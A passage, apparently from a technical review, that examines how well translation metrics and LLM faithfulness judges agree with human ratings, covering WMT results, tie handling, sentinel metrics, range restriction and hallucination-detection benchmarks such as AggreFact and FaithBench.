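|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | reference | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| chrF | reference | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | source | 0.92 | −0.01 |

With all the systems included, the four metrics appear to agree very well with the human scores, and about equally. Without the two bad systems, BLEU is clearly worse than YiSi-1, and YiSi-2 has no correlation with the human scores. Its earlier correlation of 0.92 came from scoring very bad translations lower than the rest. YiSi-2 is also the only one of the four that works without a reference, as a faithfulness judge must.

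Outliers can hide agreement as well. For Gujarati to English, YiSi-2's correlation with human judgment rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when a single system was removed, because the metric had scored that system far too high. Leaving the system out gives a fairer picture of the other ten but hides the metric's serious mistake, so it is best to report both figures. Outliers also affect faithfulness benchmarks. If one model in the benchmark invents half of its answers, almost any judge's scores will correlate well with the human labels across models.

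### Choosing between two systems

Developers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) tested metrics on that decision, using 2.3 million human judgments that Microsoft had collected over nearly three years. The judgments covered sentences from 4,380 systems, compared with around 170 systems in a WMT metrics contest. They advised against pooling Pearson correlations across languages, because some metrics' scores fall in different ranges for different languages, and used pairwise accuracy instead.

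COMET matched the human raters' choice of the better system in 83.4% of 3,344 system pairs, and BLEU did in 74.6%. A version of COMET that used no reference reached 83.2%. In about half of the pairs, the raters' preference was not statistically significant. Excluding those pairs raised COMET's accuracy to 96.5% and BLEU's to 88.2%, which implies that on the excluded pairs COMET matched the raters about 70% of the time and BLEU about 60%. Some of those mismatches must come from noise in the human ratings, so the figures that include these pairs understate the metrics' accuracy by an unknown amount.

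The type of text also mattered. For transcripts of parliamentary discussions, COMET was right 93.6% of the time and BLEU 61.5% on the 78 pairs that raters could clearly separate. A developer who relied on BLEU's much higher overall figure would have overestimated its accuracy on these transcripts.

Since 2024, WMT has ranked metrics at the system level by soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* (2024) introduced to deal with pairs that are too close to call. For each pair of systems, it takes the p-value for the hypothesis that one is better than the other, once from the human ratings (pₕ) and once from the metric's scores (pₘ). The pair then earns

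1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

and SPA is the average over all pairs. If pₕ is 0.45 and pₘ is 0.55, the metric and the raters lean in opposite directions, but neither has much evidence, so the pair earns 0.90 instead of 0. If pₕ is 0.02 and pₘ is 0.97, they disagree with confidence and the pair earns 0.05. Lavie and colleagues computed both kinds of accuracy for the 2025 contest and got almost the same figures, but SPA sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups and plain accuracy into only 10.

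They also estimated how large a difference in scores has to be to be meaningful. A gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems has an 80% chance of being statistically significant by a test on the BLEU scores. The gap has to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. For GPT-4.1 as a judge, the corresponding figures are 1.5 and 6.1. A significance test on the scores shows only that the gap would probably reappear on similar text, not that people would notice a difference in quality. Faithfulness leaderboards that publish confidence intervals around a judge's scores have the same limitation.

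### Ties

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that ties hardly matter when the scores are averages over hundreds of segments, because two averages are almost never equal. Scores for single segments tie more often, because two translations without any errors get the same MQM score, and a rater may well give two decent translations 90 each.

Suppose a rater scores three translations of a segment 90, 90 and 60, and a trained metric scores them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.60. The metric correctly ranks the third translation last but misses the tie between the first two, because it almost never gives two translations the same score. An LLM judge that returns whole numbers can give equal scores. The older versions of Kendall's τ used at WMT gave no credit for predicting a tie, so they treated the two kinds of metric unequally.

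WMT's segment-level statistic for 2025 counts a pair as correct if the metric and the rater put it in the same order or if both tie it:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

Tie calibration makes the comparison fair to metrics that never produce ties. For each metric, the software first finds the threshold that gives the best accuracy, then treats any score difference below it as a tie. With a threshold of 0.05, the trained metric in the example gets all three pairs right.

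The procedure can add ties to a metric's scores but can't break them. If the rater had given 92, 90 and 60 and the LLM judge 90, 90 and 60, the judge would get the first pair wrong at any threshold. Prompted language models tend to give round numbers, so this may lower their measured agreement considerably.

### Metrics that ignore the source

In 2024, Perrella and colleagues built sentinel metrics, whose input omits either the source or the translation, and trained them on human ratings in the usual way.

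The sentinel that receives only the source can still predict that a long sentence full of idioms will probably be translated badly. This raises its correlation with human judgment when a test pools all segments, even though it can't distinguish a good translation of that sentence from a bad one. WMT therefore compares only translations of the same segment, as Perrella and colleagues recommended. The sentinel gives all of these the same score, so it predicts a tie every time. Its segment-level accuracy in 2025 was 0.193, which is the share of pairs that the raters had tied.

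The sentinel that receives only the translation still scores well when translations of the same segment are compared. In 2025 it reached 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1, which also received the source. The sentinel presumably does well because awkward or garbled text is often inaccurate too.

In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), a statistic that keeps some information about the size of differences. For every pair of translations of the same segment, PDP computes the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores. It then calculates Pearson's r between the two sets of differences. Missing a two-point gap lowers a metric's PDP score only a little, while missing a fifty-point gap lowers it a lot, and ties need no special rule. On the 2024 data, they found that PDP ranked the sentinels properly.

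Developers of faithfulness benchmarks could easily run the same check by giving a judge the answers without the source documents. If unfaithful answers in the benchmark tend to be longer or vaguer than faithful ones, the judge may still score well above chance. Its agreement with the labels in the normal test would then be partly due to style.

### The results for 2025 and 2026

In 2025, LLM judges led at the system level, but the top three metrics at the segment level were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which all compare a translation with a reference. Some judges had a larger gap between their system-level and segment-level scores than GPT-4.1 did. Claude 4 scored 0.833 at the system level and 0.352 at the segment level, and Cohere's Command A scored 0.812 and 0.382. Random errors in the judges' scores would produce this pattern.

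Ties could also explain part of the weakness at the segment level. Raters tied only about a fifth of the pairs, so a judge that gives most translations 85 or 90 must wrongly tie many pairs that raters ranked. Not all language models were weak on segments, though. TASER, an LLM judge that uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, did well at both levels. It did better with a reference, scoring 0.846 on systems and 0.549 on segments, than without one, when it scored 0.833 and 0.499.

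References helped only if they were good. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which raters ranked the human reference clearly first with pairs in which they ranked it around tenth. BLEU and YiSi-1's system-level agreement with human judgment was about 0.15 lower for the pairs with poor references.

The picture changed in 2026. *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the official results, which cover eight language pairs:

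| Metric | What it compares the translation with | System level (SPA) | Segment level (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | source | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | source | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | reference | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| GEMBA-poly, with Llama 3.3 | source | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi | source | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The best LLM judges now lead at both levels without using a reference. The Tencent team concludes that all the LLM judges clearly beat the conventional metrics, but in its own table GEMBA-poly, which runs on an older model, scores below chrF in both columns.

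It is hard to tell how much of the change since 2025 is due to better models, because the evaluation also changed. WMT switched its segment-level statistic from tie-calibrated accuracy to PDP, so the segment-level figures for the two years are not comparable, and a judge that gives many ties probably loses less under PDP. The human ratings came from the new side-by-side method. According to WMT, the references changed from fresh human translations to machine output that people had corrected or software had selected, which may have handicapped the metrics that depend on them. Still, the best judges lead chrF by a wide margin, and newer models probably account for a good part of it.

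### Flagging single outputs

A filter has to pass or stop each output on its own, without a second translation of the same text for comparison, and none of these statistics directly measures how well a metric does that. A metric could rank the translations of each text perfectly and still be useless as a filter if it gave a score of 80 to a good translation of one text and a terrible translation of another.

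Lavie and colleagues ran a test that comes closer. They called a translation catastrophic if a rater had given it less than 10 out of 100, and measured how well each metric could find such translations using a single cut-off score for the language pair. The results below are F1 scores, which fall when a metric misses catastrophic translations or flags translations that aren't catastrophic.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Russian |
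|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% | 13% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 15% |
| YiSi-1 | 79% | 43% | 47% | 11% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 25% | 29% | 14% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% | 9% |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% | 13% |

Claude 4 was the best automatic detector of bad translations on average over the six languages tested, despite its very low segment-level accuracy. YiSi-1 and chrF, the leaders at the segment level, were much worse at detecting bad Serbian translations. GEMBA-v2 was among the best at ranking systems but was poor at detecting bad translations in both Bhojpuri and Serbian. Neither the system-level nor the segment-level ranking is a good guide to which metric best filters out bad translations, so anyone who needs a filter has to test metrics on that task directly.

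The scores in the Arabic column are high, but the sentinel got 76% without seeing the translations. Flagging every translation as catastrophic gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share that are catastrophic. If p is 61%, the F1 is 76%, so most of the metrics did little or no better than a filter that rejects every translation.

Catastrophic translations were rare in Russian, and the second human rater was no better than the sentinel at finding the ones the first had marked. Because the two raters did not agree on which translations were catastrophic, Lavie and colleagues' test can't show whether any metric detects such translations in Russian. The same problem could affect tests of faithfulness scores, since the errors a filter most needs to catch may be the rare ones on which annotators disagree.

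The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Lavie and colleagues chose each cut-off to give the best result on the same translations they were testing. WMT's new contest for finding error-free segments is stricter, because participants must state their cut-off when they submit their scores. The contest ranks them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's r applied to yes-or-no labels. If 90 of 100 segments are free of errors, a system that passes every segment agrees with the raters 90% of the time but scores 0. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on good outputs and accuracy on bad ones, gives such a system 50%, the same as guessing.

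## Why agreement falls when translations are good

Metrics tend to agree less with human raters when all the translations in a test are good. They may be missing the small errors that good translations still contain. The drop could also be a statistical effect, since even an accurate metric will be less reliable at ranking translations that hardly differ. Translation researchers have argued since 2019 about which explanation is right. The same question arises for faithfulness scores. Strong language models make few unsupported claims, so when a judge agrees poorly with human raters on their answers, the cause could be the judge's mistakes or how little the answers differ.

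### The best systems of 2019

*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compared metrics with human ratings of 233 systems in 18 language pairs. For English to German, BLEU's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.97 across all 22 systems. Ma and colleagues then recalculated the correlation as they removed the worst systems step by step. With the ten best systems it was below 0.5, and with the best six or four it was negative. Two outlier systems explain only part of this fall, since the correlation was still 0.81 without them.

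In seven of the 18 language pairs, correlation with human ratings fell towards zero or below for the common baseline metrics, including BLEU and chrF, and for most of the newer metrics. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

Their own results gave some reasons for doubt. They noted that correlations become noisier as the number of systems shrinks, and that people also find it hard to rank systems of nearly equal quality. Several language pairs, such as English to Czech, showed no strong decline. For English to Chinese, the correlations rose as the weaker systems were removed.

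### Small samples

Mathur and colleagues first checked whether the decline in correlation occurred where the systems were strong. In 2019 the best systems came close to human quality in four language pairs. The correlation fell for German to English and English to German, stayed about the same for English to Russian, and rose for English to Chinese. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far worse than human translators.

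Ma and colleagues had compared large groups containing all the systems with small groups containing only the best, so quality and sample size changed together. Mathur and colleagues then kept the sample size fixed. They sorted the systems by human score and computed the correlation within a window of four systems, starting with the worst four and moving up one system at a time to the best four. They did the same with windows of eight. If metrics are worse at judging strong systems, the correlation should decline as the window moves up.

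Agreement with human scores didn't decline consistently in any language pair. In windows of four systems, it mostly fluctuated. For German to English, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 1 with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. ESIM, a trained metric, showed the opposite pattern. For English to German, YiSi-2 had a perfect correlation in some windows, although it has no correlation with the human scores once the two outliers are removed.

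Such jumps are normal in samples this small. If the human scores and metric scores of four systems are unrelated and each follows a bell curve, Pearson's r is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.7 runs from −0.80 to 0.99 for four systems, from −0.01 to 0.94 for eight, and from 0.37 to 0.87 for twenty.

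Mathur and colleagues suggested that correlations are low when the systems in a group are close in quality, whether the systems are strong or weak. They did not show that metrics are reliable for strong systems. They thought that the typical 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to settle the matter with this kind of analysis, and they called for better methods.

### Good and bad sentences

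There are far more single sentences to study than systems. Fomicheva and Specia (2019), in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, used 3,360 translations into English from the 2016 WMT contest, each with the average score of up to 15 raters. They split the translations into a worse half and a better half by human score, then computed the correlation between metric and human scores within each half. To keep the comparison fair to the worse half, they left out translations identical to the reference, because a metric that uses the reference is bound to score those correctly.

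| Metric | Worse half | Better half | Better half, without exact matches | All translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| chrF | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Metrics distinguished among good sentences better than among bad ones, the reverse of what the 2019 system results seemed to show. For chrF, the difference was no longer significant without the exact matches. A second method, which estimates the correlation around each point instead of splitting the data into groups, showed the same pattern.

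Fomicheva and Specia give two reasons why metrics have trouble scoring bad translations. First, a bad translation shares few words with the reference, so a metric can detect the difference but not measure how bad the translation is. For a Turkish sentence meaning "And they are angry at Washington, too", one system wrote "And Washington also angry". Another system left half of a different sentence in Turkish. Raters put the second translation far below the first, but BLEU gave the first 0.05 and the second 0.07. Second, bad translations contain more errors of more kinds, which are hard to weigh against each other, even for people. Two raters of the same translation differed by 34 points on average when its mean score was below 50, and by 24 points when it was higher.

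These results cover 2016 systems and metrics that compare a translation with a reference. Many translations in the better half were still flawed, so the results don't show how well metrics can rank translations that are all nearly perfect.

### Several translations of one sentence

Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues tested that more directly in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024), using MQM ratings by professionals. By then, translations without any marked error were common, making up between 19% and 63% of each of the eight sets of ratings they examined.

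They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks, in three ways. They first pooled all the translations from the 2023 contest. They then computed the correlation separately for the translations of each source segment and averaged the results. Finally, they did the same using only segments that every system had translated without a major error. The results for English to German were:

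| Metric | What it compares the translation with | All translations pooled | Translations of one source | Translations of one source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL, a newer relative of COMET | source and reference | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GEMBA-MQM | source | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| COMET | source and reference | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| CometKiwi | source | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
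| BLEU | reference | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Sample size can't explain these falls. When Agrawal and colleagues drew random samples from the pooled data, each the same size as the set without major errors, XCOMET-XL's correlation fell only from 0.713 to 0.705. This addressed the objection that Mathur and colleagues raised against the 2019 analysis.

Most metrics show much lower agreement in the second column of results than in the first. In pooled data, detecting hard source texts raises a metric's agreement, as it does for the source-only sentinel, but it doesn't help choose between two translations of the same sentence. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause, since most trained metrics learn to score one translation at a time, without comparing alternatives. BLEU's agreement rose instead, perhaps because its designers meant it for comparing translations of the same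 text.

The further fall in the last column is disputed. Developers often use metrics to choose among several outputs of a strong system, and most of those outputs have no major errors. On such outputs, even the best metric in the table correlates only weakly with the professionals' ratings. But the comparison matched the sample size, not the spread of quality. Translations without major errors all have MQM scores above −5, so their scores vary much less than those in the full set.

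### Finding translations without errors

Because ranking near-equal translations is so hard, Agrawal and colleagues also set the metrics an easier task of recognising translations in which the professionals had found no errors. They rescaled each metric's scores so that the maximum was 1, and required error-free translations to score at least 0.99.

Nine of the 15 metrics did not score such translations that high. BLEU and chrF gave the lowest scores, and COMET and other metrics trained on DA ratings also fell short. This part of the test is rather harsh, because a metric that gave every error-free translation 0.85 and every flawed one 0.70 would fail it, even though a cut-off of 0.80 would separate the two groups perfectly. The test shows that many scores are hard to interpret on their own, but not that the metrics can't tell error-free translations from flawed ones.

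Among the metrics that did use the top of the scale, XCOMET-XL and MetricX gave fewer top scores. They missed many error-free translations, but their top scores were more often correct. GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, which detect specific errors, gave top scores to more of the error-free translations but also to more flawed ones. GEMBA-MQM had the best F1 in every language pair.

However, GEMBA-MQM runs on GPT-4, and it often reported no errors in GPT-4's own translations where the professionals had marked some. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the model's own output. Alternatively, GPT-4 may fail to detect the errors it makes when translating. Either way, GEMBA-MQM would overrate GPT-4's translations in particular.

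### Range restriction

The fall in a correlation that occurs when the items compared differ little is called range restriction. It has a simple formula. Suppose that a metric's score M depends on a translation's true quality Q as follows:

M = a + bQ + e

Here a and b are constants, and e is a random error that is equally large for good and bad translations. Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality and s the standard deviation of the error. The squared correlation between M and Q is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from quality:

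r² = b²σ² / (b²σ² + s²)

Now keep only a group of translations in which the standard deviation of quality is uσ, where u is less than 1. The metric is the same as before, so b and s do not change, and the new correlation r' satisfies

r'² = b²u²σ² / (b²u²σ² + s²)

The first equation gives s² = b²σ²(1 − r²)/r². Substituting this into the second and cancelling b²σ² leaves

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

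If a metric has a correlation of 0.7 on a mixed set of translations, and the spread of quality in the better ones is 0.4 times as large, then

r' = (0.7 × 0.4) / √(1 − 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.16) = 0.28 / 0.767 = 0.37

The metric's correlation has nearly halved, though its errors are exactly as large as before. Very accurate metrics lose less at first:

| Spread of quality, compared with the full set (u) | Metric with r = 0.7 | Metric with r = 0.9 |
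|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Psychologists call the formula Thorndike's Case 2 and usually apply it in reverse, to estimate the correlation in a full group from the correlation in a selected one. For example, a university that admits students by a test sees later grades only for those who scored well, so the test predicts grades less well among them than it would among all applicants. R Documentation's page on the statistical function *rangeCorrection* gives this reverse version of the formula.

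The same effect occurs with yes-or-no labels. Suppose a faithfulness judge flags 90% of unfaithful answers and passes 90% of faithful ones. If half the answers in a test are unfaithful, the judge's Matthews correlation with the labels is 0.80. If 5% are unfaithful, it is 0.50, and if 1% are unfaithful, it is 0.26. The judge's error rates are the same in all three tests. The same judge will therefore have a lower correlation on a benchmark built from a better model's answers.

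### When the formula holds

The derivation assumes that scores rise in a straight line with quality, that the metric's errors are equally large at every level of quality, and that the group was selected on quality alone. Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the formula can still hold in some cases where the first two assumptions fail. The third is often harder to meet. Le and Schmidt (2006) point out that the formula is right only for direct selection, and that selection in practice is almost always indirect. Keeping the top systems by human score, as Ma and colleagues did, counts as direct selection if the human score is taken as the measure of quality. Comparing the systems of 2016 with those of 2026 doesn't, because the newer systems also make different kinds of errors, which may be easier or harder for a metric to detect.

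In Fomicheva and Specia's data, Meteor's overall correlation with human scores was 0.57. If those scores follow a bell curve, their spread within the better or worse half of the translations is 0.60 times the overall spread, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.39 for each half. The actual correlations were 0.31 in the worse half and 0.51 in the better half, or 0.42 in the better half without exact matches. Range restriction explains why both halves are below 0.57, but not why they differ. The difference suggests that Meteor is less accurate on bad translations.

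It also helps with Agrawal and colleagues' results, but only roughly, because those are averages of rank correlations. Range restriction alone could explain COMET's fall from 0.46 to 0.20 among translations of one source if the spread of quality shrank to 40% of its former size. For XCOMET-XL, the spread would have to shrink to 50%, and for GEMBA-MQM, to 76%. But all three metrics scored the same translations, so the spread shrank by the same amount for each. Range restriction may well account for most of the decline, but it can't explain why some metrics declined so much more than others.

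### Noisy labels and errors the metric can't see

A low correlation on good translations reflects a defect in the metric only if the metric can't detect the errors that remain. The other two possible causes are that the translations differ little in true quality and that the human labels are too coarse or too noisy to record the differences.

Noise in the ratings lowers agreement more when the translations vary less in quality. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.5 on a mixed set of translations, so half of the variance in each rater's scores is true quality and half is noise. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.4 times its former size, the variance due to quality falls to 0.16 times. If the noise stays the same, the raters' scores now correlate at only 0.16/1.16, or 0.14. The highest correlation a perfect metric could reach with either rater is the square root of the correlation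 between the raters, so it drops from 0.71 to 0.37. In practice the drop may be smaller, since Fomicheva and Specia found that people rate good translations more consistently than bad ones.

Coarse labels produce ties, which count against metrics with continuous scores. Translations without a major error mostly have MQM scores of 0, −1, −2, −3 or −4, so many of them tie. GEMBA-MQM counts errors as the raters do, so it can produce the same ties. This may be why its agreement with the raters fell the least.

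A second human rating of the same translations helps to separate these causes from a real defect in the metric. If the second rater agrees with the first no better than the metric does, the metric's low agreement is not evidence against it. If the second rater agrees much more closely, people can see a difference that the metric misses.

An LLM judge can miss translation errors that it would make itself. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who created the Last Translation Benchmark, give the example of an English sentence saying that two new nurses share the men's world record for 100 metres. The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine Czech word for "nurse". A model that fails to work out the nurses' sex when it translates may fail again when it judges. It would then pass the error every time, and using more translations or more varied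 ones would not help. A faithfulness judge has the same weakness if it misreads a source document in the same way as the model that wrote the answer.

Range restriction is a practical problem even when the metric has no defect. A metric whose average score for a system is typically off by two points can separate systems that are ten points apart but is nearly useless for systems that are half a point apart. A correlation computed across systems of widely varying quality does not show this limit. It would help if developers also reported the typical size of a metric's errors in points, which under the assumptions above does not depend on the range of quality in the test.

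### Harder test sets

A text that every system translates almost perfectly is a poor test of both the systems and the metrics. Harder texts cause more errors, which usually widens the range of translation quality. Kocmi and colleagues, the organisers of the 2025 WMT translation task, introduced difficulty sampling for this purpose.

The organisers used sentinel-src-25, a descendant of the source-only sentinel metric, to estimate how hard each text would be to translate. They scored every paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the hardest documents. They then read the selection and discarded garbled texts, which are also hard to translate but make a bad test. For the speech transcripts, the sampling removed 90% of the documents, and the manual check removed about two thirds of the rest.

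The organisers had enough material to sample for difficulty only in news, speech and social media. Literary texts, which were not sampled this way, turned out to be the easiest to translate, and speech was the hardest. This result fits the purpose of the method but is weak evidence that the method works, because the organisers think mistakes in the automatic transcripts probably made the speech texts hard.

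Difficulty sampling has drawbacks. Scores on the selected texts no longer estimate how well a system translates ordinary text. The selection model was also trained on ratings of earlier translations, so it may select texts that were hard for older systems. And a harder test widens the range only if some systems handle it better than others; if they all fail equally, the range is narrow again, at the bottom of the scale.

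The Last Translation Benchmark relies on people to find the difficult cases. Its first version contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. Contributors submit a text, image, recording or video with a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. For the nurses, the rule is that the Czech word must not imply that they are women. At least eight of ten automatic translations must break a rule, the human translation must satisfy every rule, and another contributor reviews the example. An LLM judge then checks new translations against the rules.

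The rules directly target errors that a judge might miss, since a model that would not have noticed the nurses' sex can still check for it when given a rule. The result is also easier to interpret than most metric scores, because it is the percentage of examples a system gets right. For contrast, Zouhar and colleagues show an ordinary sentence from the 2026 WMT test with four Czech translations. A human rater gave them 70, 90, 100 and 90, and their metric scores were 86.0, 79.5, 83.2 and 84.4, so the translation the rater liked least had the highest metric score. They consider most of the marked errors in that example matters of taste.

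Handwritten rules check only the failures their writers thought of, so a translation can satisfy all of them and still be wrong elsewhere. Zouhar and colleagues say the benchmark is meant to find weaknesses, not to estimate the quality a typical user would experience. Pass rates also start out low by design, because the benchmark accepts an example only if nearly all current systems fail it.

### Rating systems that are close to human quality

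Giving raters more time may help, as harder texts do, because hurried raters may miss differences between systems that look equal. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, using the 2024 WMT translations from English to Russian. They had 13 professional translators re-rate the human reference and the seven best systems without time pressure.

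The new protocol, RATE, has ten main error categories, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. For comparison, a second group repeated WMT's own ESA method. Its members were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but not necessarily translators.

| | Original WMT ratings | ESA repeated by the second group | RATE by professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment and system | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
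| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups of systems that differ significantly | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Seven of the eight systems were statistically indistinguishable on the original ratings, but the professionals separated almost all of them. The gap between the best and the seventh system grew from 4.9 points to 9.6 with RATE. So the translations varied more in quality than WMT's ratings showed, and a metric that ranked them correctly would have received little credit for it in 2024.

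Most of the improvement seems to come from the raters and the time they took. The second group used almost the same method as WMT and still found five times as many errors. The professionals also marked about eight times as many major errors as WMT's raters, 1.74 per segment against 0.22. A longer list of errors is not necessarily better, because careful raters can also mark harmless wording choices, but major errors are harder to dismiss as pedantry. The study covers a single language pair, and its statistically clear differences show that the raters were consistent but do not establish that they were right.

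The separate scores for accuracy and fluency also suggest that the best systems may now be more accurate than the human translation but still less fluent, a difference that a single score had hidden. A metric that rewards accuracy and one that rewards fluency could therefore rank the systems and the human translator in opposite orders, and each would agree with the professionals on the quality it measures.

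## How well faithfulness judges do on strong models

Most tests of faithfulness judges report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on unfaithful outputs (sensitivity) and on faithful ones (specificity). Guessing scores 50%. Unlike a correlation, balanced accuracy doesn't fall just because unfaithful outputs become rarer, so if judges score lower on stronger models, either the remaining errors are harder to detect or the human labels are less reliable.

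### Three generations of summarisers

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine sets of human-labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. They sorted the summaries by the generation of the model that wrote them and tested nine detectors on each group. The oldest models predate the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. The newest were BART, PEGASUS and T5, the leading summarisers before ChatGPT. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, balanced accuracy was as follows:

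| Detector | Oldest models | Early Transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes-or-no verdict | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| Average of all nine detectors | 72.6% | 66.9% | 59.8% |

The average fell by 13 points, even though each detector that needed a cut-off had a separate one for each generation of models. Tang and colleagues explain that the oldest models made obvious errors, such as repetition. Those models also wrote 70% of the test summaries, so a single score for the whole set mostly measured how well detectors caught errors that newer models no longer made. QAFactEval was the best detector on the oldest group but only fifth on the newest.

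Detector scores did not fall on XSum, whose summaries are shorter and more heavily paraphrased. The eight detectors with results for every generation averaged 58% on the oldest models and 60% on the newest. Detectors got worse only on the set where the newest models made few errors. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) lists human-labelled error rates of about 50% for BART and PEGASUS on XSum, but only 4% to 18% for the newest models on CNN and the Daily Mail.

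Subtler errors would explain the 13-point fall, but part of it may come from mistakes in the labels, which lower a judge's score more when real errors are rare. Suppose annotators' only mistake is to mark 2% of faithful summaries as unfaithful. If 30% of the summaries are really unfaithful, a perfect judge gets a balanced accuracy of 98%. If only 5% are, more than a quarter of the "unfaithful" labels are wrong, and the same judge gets 86%. AggreFact's labels did contain mistakes. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that two of the source datasets had labelled differently, and corrected the labels by hand.

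### Newer detectors and newer models

Tamber and colleagues ran the same detectors on summaries by BART-era models and by large language models, which helps to show whether the decline continued. The table's AggreFact column covers only the newest group above. RAGTruth has summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. TofuEval has meeting summaries by GPT-3.5 and smaller models, and FaithBench has summaries by ten models from 2024 or earlier. All figures are balanced accuracy, with each detector judging whole summaries.

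| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as a judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

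Three of the trained detectors lost 12 to 20 points between AggreFact and RAGTruth, including HHEM, whose training data contained examples from RAGTruth. Bespoke-MiniCheck and the large judges held up, and GPT-4o did better on RAGTruth's newer summaries. The sets also differ in their articles and annotators, so the comparison isn't clean. But label noise can't easily explain the drops, because other detectors scored against the same labels held up. The older detectors became much worse at telling good summaries from bad ones.

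### Summaries on which detectors disagree

Every detector did badly on FaithBench, largely because of how its developers built it. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, ran five detectors on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and looked for disagreement. They kept source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten models' summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labelled the summaries. After the removal of garbled passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained. (The version that Tamber and colleagues used has 75 passages.)

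The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and most scored between 50% and 57%. The five detectors used to select the summaries were almost bound to score low, because when they split three to two on a summary, their average accuracy on it is 60% if the majority is right and 40% if it is wrong. GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck were not used in the selection and also did poorly, so the summaries are hard for other detectors too. But Bao and colleagues stress that the results apply only to such difficult cases, so they are not evidence that judges are near chance on the ordinary output of strong models.

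The annotators also found these summaries hard. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they sometimes scored as low as 0 before the discussion. Afterward they reached 0.75 for the clear cases, but only 0.58 when they also had to separate out the questionable ones.

FaithJudge, which gives the judge other models' annotated summaries of the same article, did much better. With o3-mini as the judge, its balanced accuracy on FaithBench's clear cases was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best earlier method. It flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth's summaries, where it scored 84.9%, compared with 80.3% for o3-mini with an ordinary prompt. FaithJudge also ranked the ten models more like the human annotators did, with six pairs in the wrong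 order, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard.

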